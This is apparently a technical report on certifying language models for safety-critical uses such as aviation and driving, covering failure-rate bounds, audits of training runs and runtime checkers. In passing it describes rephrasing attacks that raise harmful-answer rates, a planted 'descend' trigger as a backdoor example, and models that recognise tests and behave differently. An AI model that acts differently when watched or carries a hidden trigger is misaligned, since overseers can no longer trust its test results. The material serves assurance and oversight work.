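After 1,000 clean hours, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million.

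Engineers may know that the same development method has worked before, but this is little help in reaching $10^{-9}$. After ten successes in ten projects, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the eleventh a 92% chance of success. They also calculate that an engineer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe it beforehand.

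A proof can support the different claim that the program probably has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recommend keeping this "probability of perfection" separate from bounds on a failure rate. This probability could apply to a tokeniser or a scheduler, but hardly to a learned function with a measurable error rate.

Accelerated testing is the more promising reply for a language model. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at 0.1 seconds per test, a system that receives ten inputs per second in service needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input per day needs 1.32 years. They set slow systems aside because they were studying real-time control, but a model that answers a crew's occasional questions is a slow system. At ten requests per flight hour, a limit of $10^{-5}$ failures per hour allows $10^{-6}$ failures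 per request. Showing this takes 3 million tests without a failure, or 35 days at one test per second. A limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour would take 30 billion tests, or about a year on 1,000 machines at the same rate.

Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle. The applicant also needs 30 billion realistic prompts and a reliable way to judge 30 billion answers. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but say that this leaves doubts about the test equipment and whatever judges the results. They also deny that their argument set one numerical limit for all software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its strictest level, but also notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

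### Two sources of chance

A language model's failures can depend on chance in two ways. The prompt varies from user to user, and with sampling, the answer to one prompt varies from run to run. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the answer to prompt $x$ is a failure, and $D(x)$ the share of requests that consist of $x$. The overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_x D(x)\, q(x)$$

Running one prompt $x$ many times bounds $q(x)$. Drawing a new prompt for every test and running it once bounds $p$. With greedy decoding on a deterministic engine, $q(x)$ is always 0 or 1, so the choice of prompt is the only source of randomness.

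Counting repeated runs of the same prompt as separate prompts can make a test look much stronger than it is. Suppose 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. A test with 3,000 separately drawn prompts would find about 30 failures. A test that runs 100 prompts 30 times each also has 3,000 runs, but it has a 37% chance of finding no failures.

Testing a model with greedy decoding gives poor evidence about a service that samples its answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

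### Bounds for a single prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds $q(x)$ in two ways. One method samples answers and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. The other searches the tree of possible answers, where each branch adds one token and the probability of a partial answer is the product of its token probabilities. If "descend" has probability 0.02 and "now" follows it with probability 0.5, the answer begins "descend now" with probability 0.01. If every answer that begins this way counts as a failure, $q(x)$ is at least 0.01. Adding the probabilities of separate failing branches raises this lower bound.

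The tree is far too large to search completely, so the program first searches branches that are both likely and suspicious. It judges how suspicious a branch is by comparing the model's internal vectors with a direction computed from 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers. A poor direction slows the search but can't make the bound wrong, because the program counts only failures it has found.

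Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on three models, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each method and setting. The table gives the results at temperature 1, with each draw restricted to the 20 most likely tokens.

| Model | Request | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive | 0 to 28.4% | $3.1 \times 10^{-14}$ |
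| Llama 3.2 3B | Ingredients of an explosive | 0 to 5.2% | $4.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Tools for hacking Wi-Fi | 0 to 9.2% | $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ways to rob a bank | 0 to 11.9% | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ingredients of an explosive | 0 to 6.8% | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ways to rob a bank | 0.06% to 13.1% | $8.2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tools for hacking Wi-Fi | 2.7% to 23.5% | $5.7 \times 10^{-16}$ |

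The intervals are wide because 1,000 tokens are only enough for a few dozen answers. The search proved that failures were possible in all seven cases, including five where sampling found none. In the last two rows, sampling found failures and gave far higher lower bounds than the search did. Most experiments used a list of forbidden words to judge answers, so an answer that named a listed chemical in a warning would also count as a failure.

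For a certifier, the larger problem is that the search gives no upper bound. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a method can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Its tool searches the same kind of tree but also tracks the probability it has not yet explored. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 90% and the failing ones 3%, the remaining 7% could be acceptable or failing, so $q(x)$ lies between 3% and 10%. Apart from rounding, these bounds are certain and need no confidence level.

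The upper bound is practical mainly for short answers. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps, the most likely complete answer has a probability of about 0.003%. The tool would have to examine an enormous number of answers to cover nearly all of the probability. The bound would be much easier to compute if the answer had to come from a short list of fixed phrases.

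To estimate a model's failure rate with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues alter its internal vectors so that it produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model as in the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it doesn't give a guaranteed bound. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure, the estimate may be too low without warning.

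### Bounds over a population of prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues also bound risk over a defined distribution of prompts, in which varying adversarial instructions surround the same request. They sampled prompts for three tasks involving private data, insecure code and toxic text. For each prompt, they used BEAVER to try to prove that the probability of an acceptable answer was below a chosen threshold. They then used a confidence interval to extend the results to the whole distribution. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for every task and each of the five models tested.

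This certificate covers both sources of chance. It certifies danger, but the same arithmetic could support approval. For example, if an applicant drew 300 prompts at random and BEAVER proved that every one was below a failure limit, the applicant could claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the prompt distribution exceeds that limit.

Rarer failures need a more efficient way to choose prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) looks for extremely long and repetitive answers, both of which matter for running time. The method runs random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, varies them to create new prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, then repeats the process. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, and after three rounds a fifth of them produce answers that exceed the limit, the estimated probability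 is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or 1 in 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 runs.

Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding, so these estimates concern only the choice of prompt. They generated the prompts by picking random points in another model's embedding space and converting them to the nearest tokens, so the prompts are nothing like what a pilot would write. They therefore say that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in service.

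*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail on 0.1% to 0.01% of inputs. At the 0.01% rate, ordinary sampling would need about 100 million tests for that precision. The paper's failure rates are again estimates, without the guarantee of a Clopper–Pearson bound.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, changing a few words in the original text can't overturn it.

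Suppose a text has $n$ words and each copy keeps $s$ of them, chosen at random, and hides the rest. If an attacker changes $d$ words, a copy hides all of the changes with probability $\binom{n-d}{s}/\binom{n}{s}$. No label's share of the vote can therefore move by more than

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

The winning label stays ahead if its lead exceeds $2\Delta$. For a ten-word input with two words kept, $2\Delta$ is 0.40 for one changed word, 0.76 for two and 1.07 for three, so a label that provably leads by 0.8 still wins after any two changes. The system can't run every possible copy, so it uses Clopper–Pearson bounds on the vote shares, and the certificate therefore holds only with a stated confidence.

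*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this to GPT-3.5, which was accessible only through its public interface. The system first shortens the text to its most important words. It then replaces the hidden words with synonyms and discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted. With 2,000 examples per task and 1,000 copies per example, it certified an average of 1.58 changed words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. Making and judging the copies was about 6.8 times as fast as with an earlier method.

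These certificates are weaker than they look. They apply to the shortened text and cover only replaced words, not added or deleted ones. The formula also assumes that the copy contains no information about a hidden word. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so it isn't clear that the limit still holds. Wang and colleagues multiply $\Delta$ by a stability factor between 0 and 1, and an applicant would have to justify any value below 1. Even a valid certificate covers every possible replacement, including "descend" for "climb", which should change the answer.

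The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the model alone, so the deployed system must also run the vote. At 0.1 seconds per run, 1,000 copies would take 100 seconds on one machine. At the 95% confidence used here, up to one certificate in 20 may be wrong.

### Thresholds set on calibration data

Conformal prediction uses test cases with known answers to decide which answers a system should return so that the correct one is likely to be among them. Each possible answer gets a score, with higher scores for answers that are less plausible according to the model. For example, the developer computes the score of the correct answer in each of 99 calibration cases and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. For a new case, the system returns every answer with a score at or below the threshold. This set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%, provided the new case comes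 from the same population as the calibration cases. The guarantee holds on average over that population and may not hold for a particular prompt.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) also uses calibration data to set a threshold, but certifies it with a Clopper–Pearson bound. The model outputs a confidence level, and the system passes the question to a person if that level is below the threshold. The study aimed for an error rate of at most 20% on the remaining questions.

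On ARC, a set of science questions, the method certified a threshold at which Qwen2.5-14B kept 99.8% of questions and got 8.1% of them wrong. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same model could keep only 43.6% and got 14.2% of those wrong. The only other combination of model and test that qualified was Qwen2.5-7B on ARC. None qualified with a 10% limit. These limits are thousands of times looser than the aviation targets for serious failures.

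The thresholds also transferred badly between datasets. With a threshold set on ARC, Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of 49.6% on TruthfulQA, almost 30 percentage points above the limit.

### When the assumptions fail

All the bounds from sampling rest on assumptions about how the applicant ran and judged the tests, and repeated attempts can easily violate them. If a developer tests 20 versions and submits the one that passed, the ordinary 95% bound no longer holds. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which bounds the share of attacks that a language-model judge misses, corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the candidates. With 20 candidates, the bound after $n$ tests without a failure rises from $3/n$ to about $6/n$. For the same reason, a developer who fixes a failure and tests again needs fresh prompts. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability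 is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds that conversation history and the state of the service can make results depend on each other.

If a judge misses 1% of failures, the bound after 3,000 tests with no reported failures rises only from 0.1% to 0.1%/0.99, or 0.101%. If it misses 90%, the bound rises to 1%. The applicant therefore has to measure the miss rate. To show that it is at most 1%, the applicant needs to test the judge on about 300 known failures, and the judge must catch them all. Those failures must also resemble the ones that the tested model would produce. Wrongly rejecting 1% of good answers raises the bound more than missing 1% of failures. The judge would report about 30 failures in 3,000 tests, and counting them all would raise the bound to 1.4%, so people would have to check every rejected answer.

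A change in the mix of prompts can matter much more. Suppose heavily abbreviated prompts make up 1% of the test but 10% of prompts in service. Running 3,000 tests without a failure limits the overall failure rate to 0.1%, but the model could still fail on 10% of the abbreviated prompts. The failure rate in service could then be 1%. In general, if no kind of prompt is more than $c$ times as common in service as in the test, the bound grows by at most a factor of $c$. There is no bound for a kind of prompt that the test left out. Zhao also warns that tests designed to provoke failures don't show how often failures occur in normal use.

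OpenAI compared such forecasts with real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The researchers had a new model write the next reply in conversations with an earlier model, then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with those seen after release. Across several releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour called "calculator hacking", with 1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 replies and 35.2 observed, a 21-fold error. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the live service, such as how tools behaved. Changes in the prompts alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. Forecasts based on representative prompts can therefore still be inaccurate if the software around the model differs.

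Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Williams and colleagues found that models thought they were being tested far less often in tests that used real conversations than in traditional safety tests, and about as often as in live use.

An average over a population of prompts does not protect against an adversary, who can look for the worst prompt and use it every time. If the service samples its answers and a prompt fails once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one failure. Greedy decoding on a deterministic engine gives the same answer every time, but the attacker can still reword the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An applicant who relies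 on statistical bounds would therefore have to keep attackers from choosing the input, for example by accepting only fixed request types from a trusted source.

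## Reproducing and bounding training

Tests and proofs about a finished model apply to its weights, regardless of how those weights were produced. A certifier may still care about training, because someone may need to check that the weights came from the approved data and procedure, and because a theorem about training might guarantee something about the model's behavior on untested prompts.

### Does anyone need to repeat the training?

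If the approved item is a file of frozen weights, inference can be repeatable even if training was not. If the weights count as parameter data, DO-178C doesn't require the applicant to regenerate them.

On one view, that is enough, because the authority approves an artefact and the test results hold for that artefact whatever its history. A second run would also reproduce every flaw in the data, so identical weights are not evidence that the model is good.

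Hatta argues that releasing a model's weights is not enough. The weights don't show which data and code produced them, and nobody can find a planted behaviour by reading a trillion numbers. The only remaining audit is to check that the stated data and code produce the released weights. This objection is strong in aviation because learning assurance rests largely on evidence about the training data. If nobody can connect those data to the weights, the certification authority has to trust the developer's claim that the model was trained on them.

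Repeatability also helps with debugging. If the prediction error jumps during training, developers can rerun the same steps to look for a numerical cause. *DeepSeek-V4* gives this as one reason for deterministic training.

Repeatable training helps less with tracing a behaviour to particular documents. A developer could remove the documents, retrain and compare the two models, and any difference would have to come from the removal. But a small change in one step also changes the rounding in every later step, so the difference may have little to do with what the documents said. The developer would still need several runs with different seeds to separate the effect of the content from the effect of rounding. The same applies when comparing a retrained version with its predecessor. The case for repeatable training is therefore strongest where the authority doesn't fully trust the supplier.

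### What has to stay the same

In each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the prediction error, and an optimiser adjusts the weights. If $S_i$ is the complete state after step $i$ and $x_i$ is the batch, then

$$S_i = T(S_{i-1}, x_i)$$

A difference of one bit in $S_i$ carries over into every later state, so a bit-identical run has to fix all of the following:

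- Data order. Developers join documents together and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so shuffling the documents with the same seed is not enough. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, points out that the tokeniser, the maximum length and the number of pieces per update must match too.
- Random numbers. Seeds determine the initial weights, the shuffling and any random choices during training. DeepSeek rounds some gradients up or down at random, so a repeat run would need the same draws.
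- Sums across GPUs. Each GPU processes part of the batch, and the system then adds up their gradients. As in inference, the number of GPUs and the order of addition have to stay the same.
- Restarts. GPUs often fail during large runs, and training resumes from a saved checkpoint. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, note that the weights alone are not enough. The checkpoint must also hold the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random generator and the place in the data.
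- Kernels. Atomic adds, which take numbers in the order in which threads finish, can change the result.

The main source of nondeterminism among kernels is the backward pass of attention. The gradient for each query is a sum of contributions from all the keys it attended to. FlashAttention gives each core a block of keys, so many cores contribute to the same query's gradient, by default through atomic adds. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated one backward pass ten times and found that the largest deviation in the gradient averaged $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ with the causal mask that language models use. With a deterministic kernel, it was zero. Most other operations can be made deterministic with little overhead at the batch sizes used in training.

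Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation, because several GPUs may send data to the same buffer at once and the order of arrival determines where each item goes. DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each sender a separate part of the buffer.

A framework's "deterministic" setting does not guarantee that a run is repeatable. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), an inference study, a rerun in BF16 matched the original at only 30% of positions, and PyTorch's deterministic mode did not fix the mismatch. The cause was an attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. Disabling that kernel made all positions match and did not slow decoding.

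### What deterministic training costs

FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode makes the cores take turns, so some sit idle. Qiang and colleagues measured a throughput loss of up to 37.9% in the attention backward pass, though a whole training run loses much less. They made the deterministic pass up to 1.28 times as fast by changing the order in which cores process their blocks. Whole transformer blocks ran about 5% faster on average, which they say matches their experience of training on thousands of GPUs.

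Achanta (2026), in *FoldAttention*, removes the waiting by adding integers instead. Before the cores start, the kernel computes a limit on the size of the sum and uses it to choose a grid. Each core rounds its contribution to that grid. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.001 and three cores contribute 0.1234, 0.2348 and −0.1111. They round these to 123, 235 and −111 steps, which add up to 247 in any order. The result is 0.247 instead of the exact 0.2471, but it is the same every time. (The real kernel uses powers of two and much finer steps.)

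On eight sets of model dimensions, this deterministic backward pass was on average 5% faster than the fastest nondeterministic one. A complete training step for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took the same time as with nondeterministic kernels, to within 0.5%. Speed is therefore no longer much of a reason to avoid deterministic attention, at least on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, for which Achanta wrote the kernels.

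### How large the repeated runs are

The published demonstrations of exact reproduction are small. Achanta trained a model from scratch three times, for 2,000 steps of about 16,000 tokens each, and got bit-identical weights. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026), a study of small language models, repeated two runs of 2,048 updates from their seeds. All the losses and the final weights matched, including in a run repeated on a second GPU of the same model. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

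DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far larger. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a million times as many as in one of Achanta's runs. Its developers built deterministic kernels for training and aimed for bitwise agreement between pre-training, later training and inference. Their report describes how the kernels achieve this, so it is evidence of a design for repeatable training at that scale. It does not appear to include a repeat of the whole run, which would take as much compute as the original.

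Open training projects give outsiders some of what they need to check a training run. EleutherAI's Pythia project (2023), for example, released 154 checkpoints for each model, along with tools to reconstruct the exact order of the training data. An outsider can rerun the steps between two checkpoints, though on other hardware the weights may not match to the bit. Hatta notes that, for open releases in general, publishing every ingredient does not guarantee that anyone can rebuild identical weights.

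### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning makes the inference engine part of the training procedure. The engine (the sampler) generates answers, a program scores them, and the training software (the trainer) makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The sampler and the trainer load the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As a result, the trainer updates a slightly different model from the one that generated the answers.

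The usual correction weights each token by

$$k = \frac{p}{q}$$

where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $q$ is the sampler's. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 1% and the trainer gives it 5%, the token counts five times.

Thinking Machines trained in three ways an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. They tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the sampler and the trainer, which is zero only if the two give identical probabilities.

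| Setup | Reward during training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Different numerics, no correction | Collapsed partway through | Spiked at about the time of the collapse |
| Different numerics, with correction | Rose smoothly | About 0.001, with occasional spikes |
| Identical numerics | Rose smoothly | Exactly 0 |

Identical numerics were therefore sufficient but not necessary for stable training in this experiment. Later work suggests that corrections are harder to get right. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares vLLM with VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's to the bit. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, without correction, the reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM and reached 0.534 with VeXact. On a smaller model, with a method that makes several updates from each batch of answers,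 two common ways of handling the old probabilities failed. Training came close to the VeXact result when it combined two corrections, capping the weights of individual tokens and discarding whole answers on which the sampler and trainer disagreed too much.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the exact correction can be unstable. When rounding changes the routing in a mixture-of-experts model, $k$ can become enormous on a few tokens, which then dominate the update. Yu and colleagues replace $k$ with

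$$\min\{k,\; 1 + \lambda(1 - p)\}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a token to which the trainer gives a probability of 90% can have a weight of at most 1.1, and one at 10% can have a weight of at most 1.9. This rule gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of the three models tested. It introduces a bias in exchange for stability.

The mismatch makes an audit harder, though it is not a hidden hazard in itself, because a collapsed model would fail its tests. The sampler's answers are the training data, so one different token can change every later weight. To repeat such a run, an auditor would need the same deterministic inference engine and training software. Xin and colleagues list four systems that make the sampler and trainer bit-identical, including those of Thinking Machines and VeXact.

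Interruptions can also distort the data. If the engine restarts interrupted answers from scratch, short answers are more likely to finish, and the model learns to write shorter ones. DeepSeek's system therefore logs every token as the engine generates it and resumes interrupted answers from the log.

### Checking somebody else's run

An auditor doesn't have to repeat a whole run to test whether a supplier followed the agreed procedure. The protocol of Xia and colleagues for fine-tuning has four steps:

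1. During training, the supplier records a hash for every step and regularly saves a complete checkpoint.
2. At the end, the supplier seals the record, so that any later change would show.
3. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random.
4. For each one, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, reruns the training up to that step and compares the results with the record.

If $k$ of $N$ steps would fail the check and the auditor picks $s$ steps, the chance of catching at least one is

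$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

If an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of catching at least one bad step is 5% when there is one, 23% when there are five and 41% when there are ten. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad step, the auditor would have to check 190 of the 200, which is close to repeating the run.

Xia and colleagues improve the odds of catching altered training steps by checking a larger share of the steps with unusual changes in loss or weights. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the group of most unusual steps included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate settings but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. They chose the number of checks knowing which steps had been altered, which a real auditor would not know.

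An exact comparison normally requires the same GPU model and software, as Cankaya found for inference. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that works across different types of GPU. The trainer computes in higher precision than it needs and then rounds, so two different GPUs usually produce the same number. When a value lies close to a rounding boundary, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor's machine rounds the same way. This method exactly reproduced a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on different types of GPU.

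If the auditor's final weights still differ, the two parties can find the first disagreement by comparing the halfway checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains it, and so on. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons, and a referee then has to rerun only one step. Xia and colleagues also cite Hawkeye, which reproduces the matrix products of NVIDIA GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor, so a referee may not need the original hardware.

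Hatta proposes making such checks general practice, modelled on the reproducible builds of conventional software, in which anyone who compiles the stated source with the stated tools gets the same binary. The proposal has seven requirements. Developers would list every input, including the exact training data, make training deterministic, and specify the tools and hardware. Independent bodies would repeat the work and publish hashes. Two more requirements concern systems that modify themselves, and the last is that the scheme be affordable. Where exact repetition is impractical, developers would state a permitted numerical difference and a statistical test for it. This tolerance would also leave room for a dishonest supplier to make small changes.

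Hatta concedes that requiring a full rebuild of a trillion-parameter model is unrealistic at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small specialised models and rebuilding only samples of larger runs. A narrow model for a cockpit function would be a natural candidate. But even a perfect rebuild only confirms that the supplier followed the procedure. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude the case in which the agreed data are themselves harmful.

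### What a theorem can guarantee about the result

Generalisation bounds limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The simplest kind relies on compression. Suppose the trained model fits into a file of $C$ bits, so that it is one of at most $2^C$ possible models. Score each of $n$ independent training documents by the share of tokens that the model predicts wrongly. For one fixed model, the chance that its average error on new documents exceeds its training error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Multiplying this by $2^C$ covers every model that training could have chosen. Setting the result equal to $\delta$ gives, with confidence $1 - \delta$,

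$$\text{error on new documents} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 8 million documents and a model compressed to a million bits, the last term is about 0.21, or 21 percentage points. For a model with 8 billion weights in BF16, it is about 74, which makes the bound uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 1.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, trained a model of GPT-2's size in a way that made its weights highly compressible, which let them prove that its average loss on new text is at most 12.12 bits per token. The bound is meaningful because guessing at random from the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 15.62 bits. It is still weak, because 12.12 bits corresponds to choosing among about 4,450 equally likely tokens.

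A follow-up paper from the same year, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counts tokens instead of documents, which makes $n$ far larger. It obtains meaningful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. However, these bounds apply to newly sampled next tokens after contexts from the training data, not to new contexts.

An applicant who can collect fresh data will usually get a better bound for EASA's generalisation objective (LM-04) by testing the model on those data. The developer fixes the model before seeing them, so the bound needs no compression term. With a million fresh documents, the allowance at 95% confidence falls to 0.12 percentage points, regardless of model size.

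Neither kind of bound limits the worst case, because both concern averages over text like the sample. If a model fails on every prompt of a type that makes up one in a million documents, its average error rises by at most 0.0001 percentage points. A supplier could also train a model to answer "descend" whenever a certain nonsense phrase appears. The phrase would almost never occur in ordinary text, so the average loss, and any valid bound on it, could stay almost unchanged. The loss also measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, including their mistakes. A bound on the pretrained model's loss no longer applies once reinforcement learning has changed the weights.

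## Enforcing limits outside the model

No proof or test described so far puts a useful worst-case limit on what a large language model will write. Engineers have long faced this problem with other components. They usually leave the component unproved and add a simpler part, which they can prove, that checks its output and can overrule it. They call this runtime assurance.

Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that need not be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller is active. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. According to *GURU* (2026), they have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft.

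### A language model that proposes a speed

Suppose a language model proposes a speed for a car. Every 0.1 seconds, a checker written in conventional code compares the proposal with the distance $d$ that the sensors have confirmed as clear. Let $w$ be the proposed speed or the current speed, whichever is higher. The checker accepts the proposal if

$$w r + \frac{w^2}{2b} \le d$$

Here $r$ is the longest time before the brakes act, including the wait for the next check, and $b$ is the minimum deceleration the brakes will deliver. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the distance covered while braking. With $r = 0.5$ s and $b = 5$ m/s², a car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 75 metres from 25 m/s. If 60 metres are clear, the checker accepts 20 m/s and rejects 25 m/s.

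The checker accepts a speed only if the car could travel at that speed until the next check, then brake and stop within the clear distance. At the next check, either the checker accepts a speed again or the car brakes. A car that starts from rest therefore always has room to stop.

The system also needs a rule for late answers. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) models such systems with a controller that keeps the last value when a call to the language model times out. That would be dangerous here unless the checker tests the old value again. At 20 m/s with 60 metres clear, one second without an answer leaves 40 metres, which is too little. If the checker retests the old speed every 0.1 seconds, it brakes in time, however long the language model takes to answer.

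| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The car can always stop within the clear distance | The formula, the checker's code and timing, the sensors, the brakes and the road |
| A valid command arrives every 0.1 seconds | The checker and the fallback |
| The speed suits the traffic and the passengers | The language model |
| The car gets to its destination | The language model |
| The same situation always leads to the same speed | The model and its inference engine |

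The first two claims require true values for $r$ and $b$, but not repeatable logits or a worst-case execution time for the model. On ice, $b$ might be 1 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s would take 210 metres. Both claims also assume that nothing moves into the clear stretch.

The driving coach built by Prahlad and colleagues shows why the speed rule has to be enforced outside the model. A fallback in conventional code can brake or pull over if the model answers late, but the speed rule was only in the prompt. It required an intervention if the distance was 25 metres or less and the speed was above 2.5 m/s, which one line of ordinary code could have checked. When the smallest model failed to stop the car, the fallback couldn't help because it reacts to late answers, not wrong ones.

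*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that a Simplex design doesn't by itself assign a safety level to either of its parts or show that they are independent. An applicant would still have to analyse shared sensors, power, processors and memory, and show that the monitor reacts early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe. If the distance sensor reads 80 metres when the true distance is 40, the monitor will accept a speed that is too high. The fallback also depends on the application, since a car can stop but an aircraft in flight can't. An assistant that suggests radio frequencies could show nothing and leave the crew to look the frequency up.

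A checker of this kind prevents one sort of harm but doesn't test whether the output is good, so a model that always proposes a speed of zero passes every check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most runtime filters check limits such as collisions and road boundaries, but not whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission.

Du and Chan recommend using a language model only as a slow supervisor that adjusts targets for a fast conventional controller. They argue that if the model's errors are limited and the controller tolerates limited disturbances, the whole system should stay close to its intended behaviour. They call this a design template, not a theorem, and regard the widespread lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. A checker can at least limit the model's errors. If it only lets through speeds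 between 0 and 22 m/s, the model's error can't exceed 22 m/s.

### Forcing the output into a grammar

The checker can read a speed only if the model's answer contains one in the expected place. Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees this by removing, at each step, every token that would break a formal grammar.

Let $L$ be the set of outputs that the grammar permits and $s$ the text so far. The engine allows a token $t$ only if $s$ followed by $t$ is the beginning of some text in $L$, and the end token only if $s$ is itself in $L$. It sets all other logits to minus infinity, which gives those tokens zero probability. For example, suppose the grammar permits "speed=" followed by a whole number from 0 to 30. After "speed=3", the engine allows only "0" and the end token.

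At every step, the text is the start of a valid output, and it can end only when it is complete, so every completed output parses. The engine can always either continue or end the text, provided the vocabulary has a token for each single character. Both facts concern conventional code (a parser and a mask), which developers can trace to requirements and test.

Even when a grammar constrains the output, the cap on output length can cut an answer off in the middle if the grammar includes a free-text field. The speed grammar avoids this because its longest output has eight characters, and so at most eight tokens. With the end token, a cap of nine tokens is always enough.

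The grammar doesn't guarantee that the content is correct. "speed=30" parses whether the car is outside a school or on a motorway. If the model would have answered that it can't see the road, the mask removes that answer and the model has to produce a number. The grammar should therefore include a way to decline.

The mask can also make the choice worse. Suppose the grammar permits only "keep speed" and "stop now". The model starts with "keep" 60% of the time, but then nearly always continues with "clear" and continues with "speed" only 1% of the time. It starts with "stop" 40% of the time and then continues with "now" 90% of the time. Without the mask, "stop now" has a probability of 36% and "keep speed" 0.6%. With the mask and greedy decoding, the engine picks "keep", the mask blocks "clear", and the output is "keep speed". Comparing the probabilities of the complete permitted answers would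 avoid this, and is practical when the list of answers is short.

### Proofs about guard classifiers

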